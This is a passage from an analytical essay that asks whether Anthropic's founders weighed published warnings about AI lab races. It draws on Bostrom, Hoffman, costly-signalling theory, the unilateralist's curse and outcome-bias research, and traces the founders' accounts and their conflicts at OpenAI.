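The Charter also contained an argument for staying in the race. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's defenders make much the same argument today. So by 2018 the best-known promise to stop racing and a leading justification for racing appeared a few lines apart in the Charter, and OpenAI did not explain how to choose between them.

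OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the Charter's clause on stepping aside for another project among the ways the company had arranged its incentives. By 2026 the company's emphasis had changed. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles OpenAI published that April do not mention stepping aside, although the Charter was still on its website in June. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and said that, commercially, "competition drives progress". Anthropic's founders could not have known any of this, but they could see in 2020 that the promise depended on OpenAI keeping its word.

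### What a closer race takes away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the 2013 model, gave the most careful account of why close competition is dangerous. OpenAI began with a commitment to publish its work freely, and Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined the long-run effects of such openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

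Bostrom thought this would take away two of the leader's options: pausing to work on safety, and accepting a handicap. If a safety method can only be built once the rest of the system works, and takes another six months, a leader with a year's advantage can finish it and still be ahead, but one with a month's advantage will be overtaken by someone who may be less careful. Similarly, if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use the safe one and stay ahead. Having more developers near the front also makes it likelier that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

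Openness might also speed up AI development in general, but Bostrom considered that a weaker concern than the closer race. On his analysis, whether Anthropic shortened the leader's lead matters more than whether it brought powerful AI forward by some number of months, which is what critics often ask. A new lab can shorten the lead without speeding up the field.

Bostrom also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check. Systems that share a design may share its flaws, and having many systems doesn't guarantee that any will act in people's interests.

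Some of Bostrom's analysis favours openness. Outsiders can find flaws that a developer would rather not see, and developers have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. Bostrom recommended sharing safety methods, and suggested that developers could hold each other's stock, run joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate. Anthropic could do all of these things as a new lab. But he was asking what a developer should publish, and didn't discuss whether someone should become a developer.

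### The same objection, made to OpenAI

People who worried about AI had been arguing since 2015 over whether a lab founded for safety could make things worse. The argument was mostly about OpenAI and took place largely on blogs and forums.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published a few days after OpenAI announced itself, describes a hypothetical race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. If they are evenly matched, Dr. Amoral wins by skipping the tests. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and create an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

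This objection is mainly to openness, and Anthropic never promised to give its models away. Two other parts of the post apply to Anthropic more directly. Alexander's hope depended on careful researchers gathering in one place, and a second careful lab divides them. He also guessed at why people who understood the danger would found OpenAI anyway. After talking to people in the field, he thought that the race was already heating up, and that OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by people who saw no other way to get any safety research done at the forefront of AI. Anthropic's defenders would make a similar case for founding it.

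Safety researchers did not all agree with Alexander. Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the public should oppose large, secret AI projects. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people both inside and outside the AI safety community disagreed on the question.

Ben Hoffman objected to OpenAI's existence in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). Hoffman argued that DeepMind had been comfortably ahead of everyone, so it could have taken its time if it came close to building something dangerous. In Hoffman's view, OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by giving it a close competitor, despite the good intentions of OpenAI's staff. Even careful teams can hurry out of fear of each other, because each has more reason to trust itself than the other.

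Hoffman also considered the possibility that neither company was working on anything relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In that case, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from groups working on the long-term problem. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, had just made its biggest grant ever, to OpenAI, in return for a board seat. Hoffman had talked to many people in the AI risk community who could construct a defence of OpenAI, but had found nobody who would say they personally thought founding it had been a good idea.

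Most of this argument still works if OpenAI takes DeepMind's place and Anthropic takes OpenAI's. The biggest difference is that OpenAI, the leader in 2021, already had a serious rival. In the simplest version of the 2013 model, a second team adds far more risk than a third. Someone who accepted Hoffman's argument could therefore think that OpenAI's founders had already done most of the damage, but would still have to think that Anthropic's founders added to it.

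Hoffman's evidence was thin. The post doesn't show that DeepMind worked less carefully after 2015, and Hoffman's informal poll covered only people who already worried about AI. Hoffman expected to learn more and perhaps change sides. Google's other competitors might also have narrowed DeepMind's lead anyway, in which case OpenAI's founding changed less than Hoffman thought.

One commenter on the post brought up the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, whoever most overrates the act tends to be the one who takes it. Someone considering a risky project that others could have started but didn't should take that as a sign that they may be too optimistic.

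The question came up again on LessWrong in August 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, and the replies differed. One person credited OpenAI with supporting safety researchers but thought it was trying to reach AGI too fast. Another thought that building large models early was useful because it showed people what was coming while the models were still fairly weak. A third pointed out that the answer depends on what would have happened without OpenAI. Its staff might have left the field, gone to other companies or done the same work under another name. The same person noted that those who knew most about OpenAI were the people closest to it, who had the most reason to watch what they said.

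### How mature was this literature?

By the end of 2020, what had been written about AI races was strong enough to worry someone about to start a lab. Economic reasoning, a formal model and a philosophical analysis all pointed to the same danger, and each explained how it would arise. Critics had applied the warning to a real lab with safety-minded founders and had anticipated the defence that the race was already on. OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to write a remedy into its Charter. Even without an exact figure, a prospective founder could see that another close competitor would probably make it harder for the leader to slow down, and people make many decisions about danger on weaker evidence.

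But nobody had measured the effect. By 2020 DeepMind and OpenAI had been competing for five years, so someone could have checked whether either company tested its systems for less time, or put a smaller share of its staff on safety, as the other caught up. The little evidence available could point the other way. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in stages because of safety and security concerns, which suggests that competition had not yet made it impractical to delay a release. Askell and colleagues called it an open question whether a race would cause a collective action problem, and described their work as the start of a research programme. They listed the number of developers among the things that still needed study.

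Bostrom, too, called his conclusions "tentative and preliminary", and knew of no earlier academic work that dealt directly with openness in AI. In 2017 Dafoe, a political scientist who worked on AI governance, told an audience that the field urgently needed research on strategy. Some of the basic arguments were still in question in 2020. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wanted them "much more sussed out" before encouraging people to leave other good careers for AI work.

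The literature was least useful as advice. Askell and colleagues addressed companies that already existed, Bostrom addressed developers deciding what to publish, and the Charter covered what OpenAI should do about a rival. Hoffman came closest to the founders' situation, but was judging one lab after the fact. None of them compared the options for a researcher who had lost faith in an employer: staying to argue, joining DeepMind, starting an institute that trained no large models, or starting another frontier lab. Nor did they work out when an unusually careful newcomer might be an exception, although Bostrom allowed that exceptionally altruistic groups could be an exception to one argument for openness.

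The warnings therefore justified a presumption against adding a lab, but did not show how strong it should be. The founders could reasonably have thought their case was different, because nobody had studied cases like it. But the lack of research also gave them less reason to be confident. If the arguments about AI risk were too unsettled for Garfinkel to recommend a change of career, they were also a weak basis for starting a frontier lab, which is much harder to undo. The commenter's point about the unilateralist's curse applies most strongly when the evidence is this poor, because the decision then depends more on how optimistic the decision-maker is.

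## What evidence would show whether knowledge guided the decision?

On both the failure reading and the support reading, Anthropic's founders knew the warnings about competition between labs. But people can start a lab after reading such warnings for several different reasons, and the two readings run some of these together. There are at least four possibilities:

- The founders ignored the warnings. They had read them, and may have written some, but didn't apply them to their own plans.
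- Ambition or rivalry outweighed the warnings. The founders wanted to run a lab, or to beat OpenAI, and found a justification afterwards.
- The founders weighed the warnings, and founding still seemed better than the alternatives.
- The founders looked for guidance in the warnings and found no clear advice for a small group deciding alone.

The failure reading covers both ignoring the warnings and overriding them, while the support reading requires that the founders weighed them. If the founders found no clear advice in the warnings, both readings are wrong, because their knowledge neither held them back nor gave them a reason to go ahead. This is quite plausible, because the warnings contained little practical advice.

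### What each possibility predicts

| What happened | Records from the time | Conditions for stopping | Costly restraint | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders ignored the warnings | Plans cover research, money and hiring, and barely mention competition | None | Rare, and only for business reasons | Little discussion of whether the lab adds to the race |
| Ambition or rivalry outweighed them | Arguments about the race appear after the decision, and all favour it | Vague, with the founders as judges | Common while it is cheap, rare once rivals gain from it | Almost any news becomes a reason to continue |
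| Founders weighed them | A comparison with other options from before the decision, including the case against | Specific enough for outsiders to check | Some, even when rivals gain from it | Plans change when an assumption fails |
| Founders found no clear advice | Open doubt, requests for advice, disagreement among well-informed people | Tentative, and often revised | Uneven, because nobody is sure what helps | Plans change as research improves |

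Jack Clark and Amanda Askell had helped write OpenAI's case for cooperation on safety, so at least some people at the new company knew the warnings well. But they may not have thought of those warnings when planning their own careers.

It is harder to tell whether the founders weighed the warnings or overrode them, because in both cases they would have produced arguments for founding the company. The timing of those arguments helps, since a justification that first appears after people have resigned and raised money is more suspicious than an earlier one. It also matters whether the founders judged themselves as strictly as they judged others, for example whether a founder who distrusted OpenAI because commercial pressure was distorting its decisions also asked what that pressure would do to a new company with the same costs.

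The answer may differ among the seven founders and across the three decisions. A person could leave OpenAI after careful thought about safety and later move to the frontier mainly out of rivalry.

Missing records are only weak evidence, because companies rarely publish their early plans. Suppose that a careful founding leaves a written comparison of the options that becomes public within a few years 20% of the time, and a careless founding does so 5% of the time. If we start at even odds, finding such a document raises the probability of a careful founding to 80%, while not finding one lowers it only to 46%. (These numbers are invented, like all the probabilities for founders in the rest of this section.)

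### Talk and promises

Evidence favours one reading only if it is more likely under that reading than under the other. Imagine 200 labs founded by people worried about AI, of which 100 fit the support reading and 100 fit the failure reading. If we pick one at random, the odds are even before we look at any evidence.

Now suppose that the founders of 90 of the labs in the support group and 80 in the failure group publicly say they are concerned about the race. Of these 170 labs, 90 fit the support reading, so a statement of concern raises the probability of that reading from 50% to 53%.

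The figure for the failure group is high because founders have reasons to express concern whatever they believe. A new safety-minded lab needs researchers and investors who care about safety. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on signals between states, starts from the problem that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know or intend if others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. Twenty independent statements of this kind would raise the probability to 91%, but twenty essays by the same people, who have the same reasons to write them, are closer to one statement.

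A promise that becomes hard to keep is more informative. Suppose 70 labs in the support group keep such a promise, but only 20 in the failure group do.

- If a lab keeps the promise, the probability that it fits the support reading rises from 50% to 78% (70 out of 90).
- If a lab drops the promise, the probability falls to 27% (30 out of 110).

Before the promise comes due, it is still mostly talk.

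CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if they fail to follow through. CSET describes four kinds:

- tying hands, such as publicly committing to test AI models;
- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities;
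- instalment costs, which the sender goes on paying later, such as continuing checks on AI systems;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays first but may later recover, such as investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

The spending that a lab like Anthropic can recover is the least useful as evidence of motive. Research into what happens inside a model may prevent accidents, but it may also produce a better product, so an ambitious founder with no interest in the race would have a reason to pay for it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls a related problem fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A lab can announce that it is delaying a model for safety when the model wasn't ready anyway. A delay counts as a sacrifice only if the lab loses something it could otherwise have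 had, and loses more than it gains from a better reputation.

Dropped promises can also be ambiguous. According to The Next Web, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained a weakening of the company's safety policy by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". We would expect this explanation from someone whose rivalry with other labs had outweighed caution, but also from someone who had weighed the warnings, hoped that rivals would follow Anthropic's example, and changed the plan when they didn't. To tell which, we would want to know whether the company had said in advance that the promise depended on what its rivals did.

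The numbers also depend on the lab's founders being the ones who keep or drop the promise, under roughly the same pressures as in 2021. By 2026 Anthropic had far more staff and investors than in 2021, so its conduct now is weaker evidence about the founders' reasons then. If a kept promise were 60% likely under the support reading and 40% likely under the failure reading, keeping it would raise the probability of the support reading only from 50% to 60%.

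### Memory and motivated reasoning

Founders' later accounts may also be wrong because people misremember their own plans. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firm's current strategy, then asked them two years later what the strategy had been at that time. In 58% of cases the second account did not match the first. The errors seemed to be systematic, and Golden thought they could come from poor memory or a wish to make past behaviour look good.

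Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined this work in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and were less pessimistic. They concluded that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure that produces them is reliable enough. But an essay or a podcast interview is a weak measure, and Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay came nearly six years after the departures. The essay would be stronger evidence if a note from 2020 made the same argument.

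Even a note from 2020 might contain motivated reasoning, in which people evaluate evidence to favour the conclusion they want. Economists have studied this in legal disputes, where both sides see the same facts. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that the two economists ran with coauthors. In one, students took opposite sides in a simulated dispute over a motor accident and tried to settle before trial. Their predictions of the claim's value and their views of a fair settlement both leaned towards their own side. The more biased they were, the more often they failed to settle.

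Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to participants evaluating information selectively, which they could do without lying or even noticing that they were being partial. A founder could similarly read every paper on AI races, write an honest memo about them and still give too much weight to the arguments for starting a lab. The founders also had more at stake than students in an experiment, because starting a lab offered them influence, independence from managers they reportedly distrusted and possibly a great deal of money.

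So the table may draw too sharp a line between weighing the warnings and overriding them, and sincerity doesn't show which the founders did. But Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found in *Creating Convergence* that a simple intervention could reduce the bias and help the two sides of a dispute settle. Evidence that the founders took their own precautions, such as asking a well-informed critic to argue against the plan before they committed to it, would favour the support reading more than another memo defending the plan would.

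### Twenty people who could start a lab

Even if we learned exactly why Anthropic's founders went ahead, we would not know how strongly knowledge of AI race risks constrains people in general, because nobody studies the labs that people decided not to start.

The commenter who raised the unilateralist's curse against OpenAI was using an idea from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider N people who can each carry out a project alone, and who each want to do so only if it is good for everyone. The project is in fact harmful, but each person has a probability p of mistakenly judging it beneficial. A given person holds back with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that somebody goes ahead is

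1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that twenty people are able to found a frontier lab, and that warnings about race risks independently dissuade each of them with a probability of 95%. Each then has a 5% chance of founding a lab, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A lab would therefore probably appear even though the warnings were very effective. Its founders would be the people least persuaded by the warnings, and an observer who looked only at them would conclude that warnings don't work.

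By comparison, if warnings dissuade each person only 80% of the time, somebody founds a lab 99% of the time. If we start at even odds between the two, learning that someone founded a lab raises the probability of the weaker warnings only to 61%. Learning that exactly one person founded a lab and the other nineteen did not would instead make the stronger warnings 87% likely. The people who stayed out are therefore more informative than the one who didn't, but they are much harder to count, because many people who could have started a lab in 2020 had other reasons not to, such as a good job at Google.

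In the model, the unilateralist's curse arises even though everyone cares only about the common good and is as likely to err toward pessimism as optimism. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the comparison with an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. So founding Anthropic could have been a mistake even if its founders weighed the warnings honestly.

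Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how much more cautious people who know about the curse should be. Each person should consider what the project is likely to be worth if their estimate is the highest in the group, because that is when their decision makes the difference. In one example, the project's true value and the errors in people's estimates both typically vary by about 1 unit. If only one person can act, they should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

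Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, so the paper also suggests simpler methods. People can share their information and reasoning, or go ahead only if they think a majority of those able to act would approve. The paper had been in print for almost five years when the founders left OpenAI, so we can look in the record for signs that they followed its advice. A founder who took it seriously would have asked well-informed people outside the group whether they approved, and would have treated any reluctance as evidence about the plan.

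### Does the calculation fit Anthropic?

The model assumes that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. The founders would say this doesn't describe them, because they argued that a lab run by people who cared about safety would be better than one run by others. If so, the fact that nineteen other people declined to start a lab is weak evidence about whether the founders should. But each of the nineteen might also have thought they would be unusually careful. If they all differ mainly in how much they overrate their own carefulness, the person who overrates it most is the most likely to start a lab, which is another form of the curse. The experiments on self-serving bias suggest that overrating oneself in this way is common.

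A defender can also object that one optimist was not enough to found Anthropic, which needed a team of researchers and outside investors, any of whom could have refused. If a lab needs three people to agree, and each independently has a 5% chance of agreeing, then a group of three has a 1 in 8,000 chance of going ahead. With twenty such groups, the chance that any lab is founded is still only about 0.25%. On these assumptions Anthropic's founding would be very surprising, and we would have to conclude either that the warnings deterred far fewer than 95% of people or that the case for founding had convinced several people who checked it.

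That argument depends mostly on the assumption that the opinions were independent. The founders had spent years together at OpenAI, and anyone who disagreed with the plan could stay out, as Paul Christiano did. Investors are also easier to replace than founders. If one refuses, the company can ask another, so a new lab needs only a few willing investors out of many, which is the situation that produces the curse. The agreement of a team and its backers is some evidence that the plan was reasonable, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

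Shared opinions affect the original calculation too. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that people's information is usually not independent. If the twenty potential founders had read the same posts and talked to the same friends, they might fall into four groups, each with a single opinion. The probability that someone founds a lab is then 19% instead of 64%. If all twenty share one opinion, it is 5%.

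In that last case, a founding would be much more informative. It would happen 5% of the time if the warnings dissuade people 95% of the time, and 20% of the time if they dissuade people 80% of the time, so seeing one would raise the probability that the warnings are the weaker kind from 50% to 80%. How much we can learn from Anthropic's founding about people in general therefore depends on how alike the potential founders' judgements were. The people who worried about AI in 2020 were a small community and talked to each other a lot, but they disagreed in public about whether OpenAI should exist, so the number of independent judgements was probably somewhere between one and twenty.

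### Judging the decision by how it turned out

Critics of the unilateralist's curse point to history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the 2016 paper's concession that people who defied their contemporaries seem to have driven much progress. One of the paper's examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak.

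Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, so a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right balance. The second point is less reassuring about AI because scientists, they argue, now win prizes for originality and may face little pressure to conform. The same seems true of people who start technology companies.

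Looking back at successful mavericks also risks confusing a good decision with a good result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people make this mistake even when they have all the relevant information. They gave 20 undergraduates 15 descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points, though the physician knew the same things in both versions.

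The sample was small, and each student saw both versions of a case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery part with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

It would also be a mistake to judge the founders' decision by Anthropic's valuation or by any serious accident with one of its models. Like a surgeon deciding whether to operate, they couldn't know the result when they chose, and a sensible decision can turn out badly.

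Outcomes are still relevant in two ways, according to Baron and Hershey. When we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect that they overlooked something. Outcomes can also improve our estimates for similar decisions later. If rival labs did copy Anthropic's safety practices, people thinking of starting another lab could reasonably expect that to happen again, but this wouldn't show that the founders had good reason to expect it in 2021.

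## What did the founders and first investors know, and how did they use it?

For at least seven years before he left OpenAI, Dario Amodei had been arguing about the dangers of advanced AI with people who studied them. It is less clear how he and the other founders used that knowledge when they planned Anthropic. In the company's first year or so, he and Daniela Amodei mostly explained the founding by the research they wanted to do. In November 2026, he explained it by the effect he had hoped it would have on other labs.

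### What the founders had read and written

In October 2013, the month the first formal model of an AI race came out, Amodei met staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to argue about their strategy. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. MIRI (2014) described him as part of the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting and was also part of that community. Amodei had followed GiveWell since 2007 or 2008, and he and Daniela gave small sums to groups fighting malaria while they were students.

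Amodei came to the meeting as a critic. In the transcript from MIRI (2013), Karnofsky begins by recalling many conversations in which he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, had called MIRI's strategy bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gave the example of an AI that maximises smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt thought failures of this kind implausible. Amodei also doubted that having parts nobody fully understood would necessarily make an AI dangerous. He and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to get people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. The published list of their disagreements does not mention competition between developers.

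In 2016 Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others. It describes how machine learning systems could cause accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions only mention cleaning. Anthropic listed the paper among its team's earlier work when it launched. The paper shows that two founders took the dangers seriously enough to research them, but it is about designing safer systems rather than how many companies should build them.

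The evidence that Amodei had thought about AI races comes from his time at OpenAI. A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, reports that in the autumn of 2017 he hired an ethics and policy adviser, who gave a presentation to OpenAI's leaders. The adviser proposed that OpenAI, then a non-profit, could coordinate the other AI companies and eventually help bring about something like an international agreement on advanced AI. Amodei also reportedly contributed more than co-founder Greg Brockman to OpenAI's Charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival.

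Jack Clark and Amanda Askell had written about cooperation between labs in 2019, so the new company had at least three people who had worked on the problem directly. The founders also had close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky had shared a house in San Francisco with the Amodeis, later married Daniela, and sat on OpenAI's board.

The founders had therefore come across the warnings, though the evidence is stronger for Amodei and Clark than for the other five. Amodei later said that all seven had long known the arguments about AI safety, but those arguments are mostly about what an AI might do, and someone could know them well without having thought much about competition.

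### How the founders explained the company at first

In its launch announcement in May 2021, Anthropic described its research goals, investors and hiring plans but did not mention competition between labs. In its next funding announcement, in April 2022, it again said it would use the money to study the safety of large models.

Two people familiar with the split gave the Financial Times a different reason. In its report from the day of the launch, quoted in *Anthropic AI* (Matuschak, 2023), they traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. This suggests that some of the group worried about commercial pressure. That was a reason to leave OpenAI, but the founders would still have needed a reason to think the same pressure would not affect a new company.

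The most detailed early account is *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a March 2022 interview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Daniela Amodei said the founders had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who shared a view of AI and safety. Dario Amodei described the bet as "scaling plus safety". They expected larger models to be a big part of the path to artificial general intelligence, so they wanted to study safety on large models. They had been making this bet inside OpenAI, and concluded that it would be better to have an organisation that could make every strategic decision with the bet in mind.

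This explains why they wanted their own organisation, but it doesn't show whether the world would be safer with another one. Amodei also compared large models to a computing cluster or an office, which an organisation needs whatever its goal, and said that what mattered was what people did with the models. Someone worried about races would disagree, because another company with large models can put pressure on its rivals even if it uses them only for safety research.

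Amodei did talk about races when the interviewer, Lucas Perry, raised the subject about half an hour in. He said Anthropic had to strike "a balance". It needed large models for its research, but it should not race ahead, build models much bigger than those of other organisations, or stir up excitement about the latest advances. It should work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", set a good example and encourage others to do the same. He had also been wary of hype in 2016. According to To Vima, he and Karnofsky argued that year against Brockman's idea of telling all Americans how much AI might change their lives, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first.

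Daniela Amodei thought governments, universities and non-profits could help to "disarm race dynamics". She had worked at Stripe, a payments company, where she was always aware that regulators watched financial services closely. She was surprised that AI had so few rules. She said a company that didn't want to make the race worse had "no clear guidelines around how to do that now", so every lab was working it out alone.

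Her remark is the best early evidence that the founders may have looked for guidance and not found it. She was describing how to run a lab, and the company was already a year old, so we can't tell from her remark whether she had looked for guidance on starting one. But someone who had ignored the race literature would probably not have pointed out this gap.

The early accounts therefore do discuss race dynamics, but only in answer to a question. The interview shows that by March 2022 the founders accepted that a lab like theirs could make a race worse, and had a rule of thumb for limiting the harm. It doesn't show that they weighed this harm against the benefits before they founded the company. They had little reason to go through the case against their own company in an interview about research and recruitment, so we can't infer much from its absence there.

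The founders had thought about the commercial pressure they would face. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company whose directors can put a stated public purpose ahead of profit. Daniela Amodei understood the law to mean, for example, that shareholders couldn't sue over lost income if the company held back a language model for more research because it thought the model was unsafe. Dario Amodei thought the structure was useful mainly because it let investors and employees know what to expect.

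This is some evidence that the founders judged themselves by the standard they applied to OpenAI, but it deals with only part of the problem. A public benefit corporation that delays a model can still lose customers to a rival, and its directors have to care about that if the company needs the income to stay near the frontier.

### How Amodei explained it in 2026

By November 2026 Amodei was describing a more ambitious plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the founders believed a careful company could reduce the risk from every AI company's models, not only its own. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices push rivals to match them. He gives several ways this could work. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so rivals have to copy the practices to compete for staff.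 And if Anthropic publishes its risk analyses, the public can oversee AI better.

The essay also contains the comparison that was missing in 2022. Amodei writes that if Anthropic operated in this way, it could reduce the overall risk compared with a world without it. He admits a tension between the greater ability of a leading company to pull others up and the fact that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether or not the argument is sound, it is the sort of reasoning the support reading requires.

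But the essay came out nearly six years after the decision, in the month Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei had strong reasons to present the founding as part of a consistent plan, and he may remember it that way. Most chief executives in Golden's study misremembered their firms' strategies after only two years.

The 2022 interview is a partial check on Amodei's memory. It already included the ideas of setting an example, encouraging others and publishing safety work for other organisations to use, so he didn't invent them for the 2026 essay. His confidence that good practices spread also fits what he told MIRI in 2013, when he thought people would rally behind safety fairly easily.

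Other parts of the account seem to have changed. In 2022 Amodei said there was "a limited amount that one organization can do", and hoped Anthropic could help a bit with the broader questions. He called the argument that AI might threaten humanity "at least potentially legitimate", but wasn't sure how useful it was to talk about it a lot. In 2026 he recalled a "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all, and a plan to greatly reduce the risk for the whole industry. In 2022 he wanted Anthropic to be close to the frontier without racing ahead. By 2026 he thought the plan worked best for the leader, though he said it still worked to some extent for a company that was behind.

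Some of his evidence could not have influenced the founding. To show that rivals copy good practices, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they had chosen Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always then took much more interest in the practices the recruits had named. If so, that might be a good reason to keep running Anthropic, but he could only have learned it after the company existed.

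A retrospective account like this shows that Amodei now accepts the race problem as a real downside of his strategy. Together with the 2022 interview, it also makes an early version of the strategy plausible. But it doesn't establish that the strategy was complete in late 2020, or that the founders would have stayed out of the race if they had found the strategy unconvincing.

The only known document from the time that comes close is a memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. As To Vima describes it, he distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public-good" companies, which research safety and address the dangers and opportunities of AI. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo supports the founders' claim that they wanted a different kind of company from OpenAI. But Amodei was already leaving when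 he wrote it, and nothing in To Vima's description suggests he considered how a 75% public-good company would affect a race if it also trained frontier models.

### Distrust, credit and control

By 2023, the explanation in the press had become simpler. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. He gave a more personal reason in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, saying, according to Business Today, that he saw no point in arguing with people he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share. He added that the market and public opinion would decide who won.

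Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) attributes the split to a fundamental disagreement between Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. If this is right, distrust and concern about safety are hard to separate, because someone who thinks a technology could kill many people has good reason to care whether the person in charge of it is open with colleagues.

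The Wall Street Journal described a longer and more personal conflict, drawing on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. It traced the conflict to the shared house in 2016, where Amodei and Brockman argued about what to tell the public. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, to list what each employee had contributed. 10% to 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic, and Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

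Amodei also considered quitting that year over an idea of Brockman's. After the adviser's presentation on coordination, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could raise money by selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason. The dispute was about race risks as well as personal, since the two men drew very different plans from the same presentation.

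In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the same two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Later disputes were about who could work on the language models that became GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who got credit for them. Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. When Amodei became vice president of research in 2019, Altman told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. By early 2020 Altman was accusing the Amodeis of plotting against him, which they denied.

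Altman went to Amodei's house near the end of 2020 to ask him to stay. According to To Vima, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman. If Amodei meant this as an offer to stay, he did not yet regard a new lab as necessary. Anthropic might never have existed if Altman had agreed.

That fits the view that the dispute was about power. It also fits someone who took the race literature seriously, because such a person should prefer more control over an existing lab to starting a competitor. It fits less well with a settled belief that the industry needed a second safety-minded lab to set an example. But a group had already formed around Amodei, and he may have named terms he expected Altman to refuse.

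There is also some evidence that the distrust had causes beyond the quarrel. Fortune (2025) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Sutskever later questioned whether Altman should lead the company to artificial general intelligence. Sutskever's doubts are especially useful evidence because Amodei had not wanted him in charge. The two accounts make it more likely that Amodei had real grounds for concern, though they don't show that he was right about Altman or that his own motives were pure.

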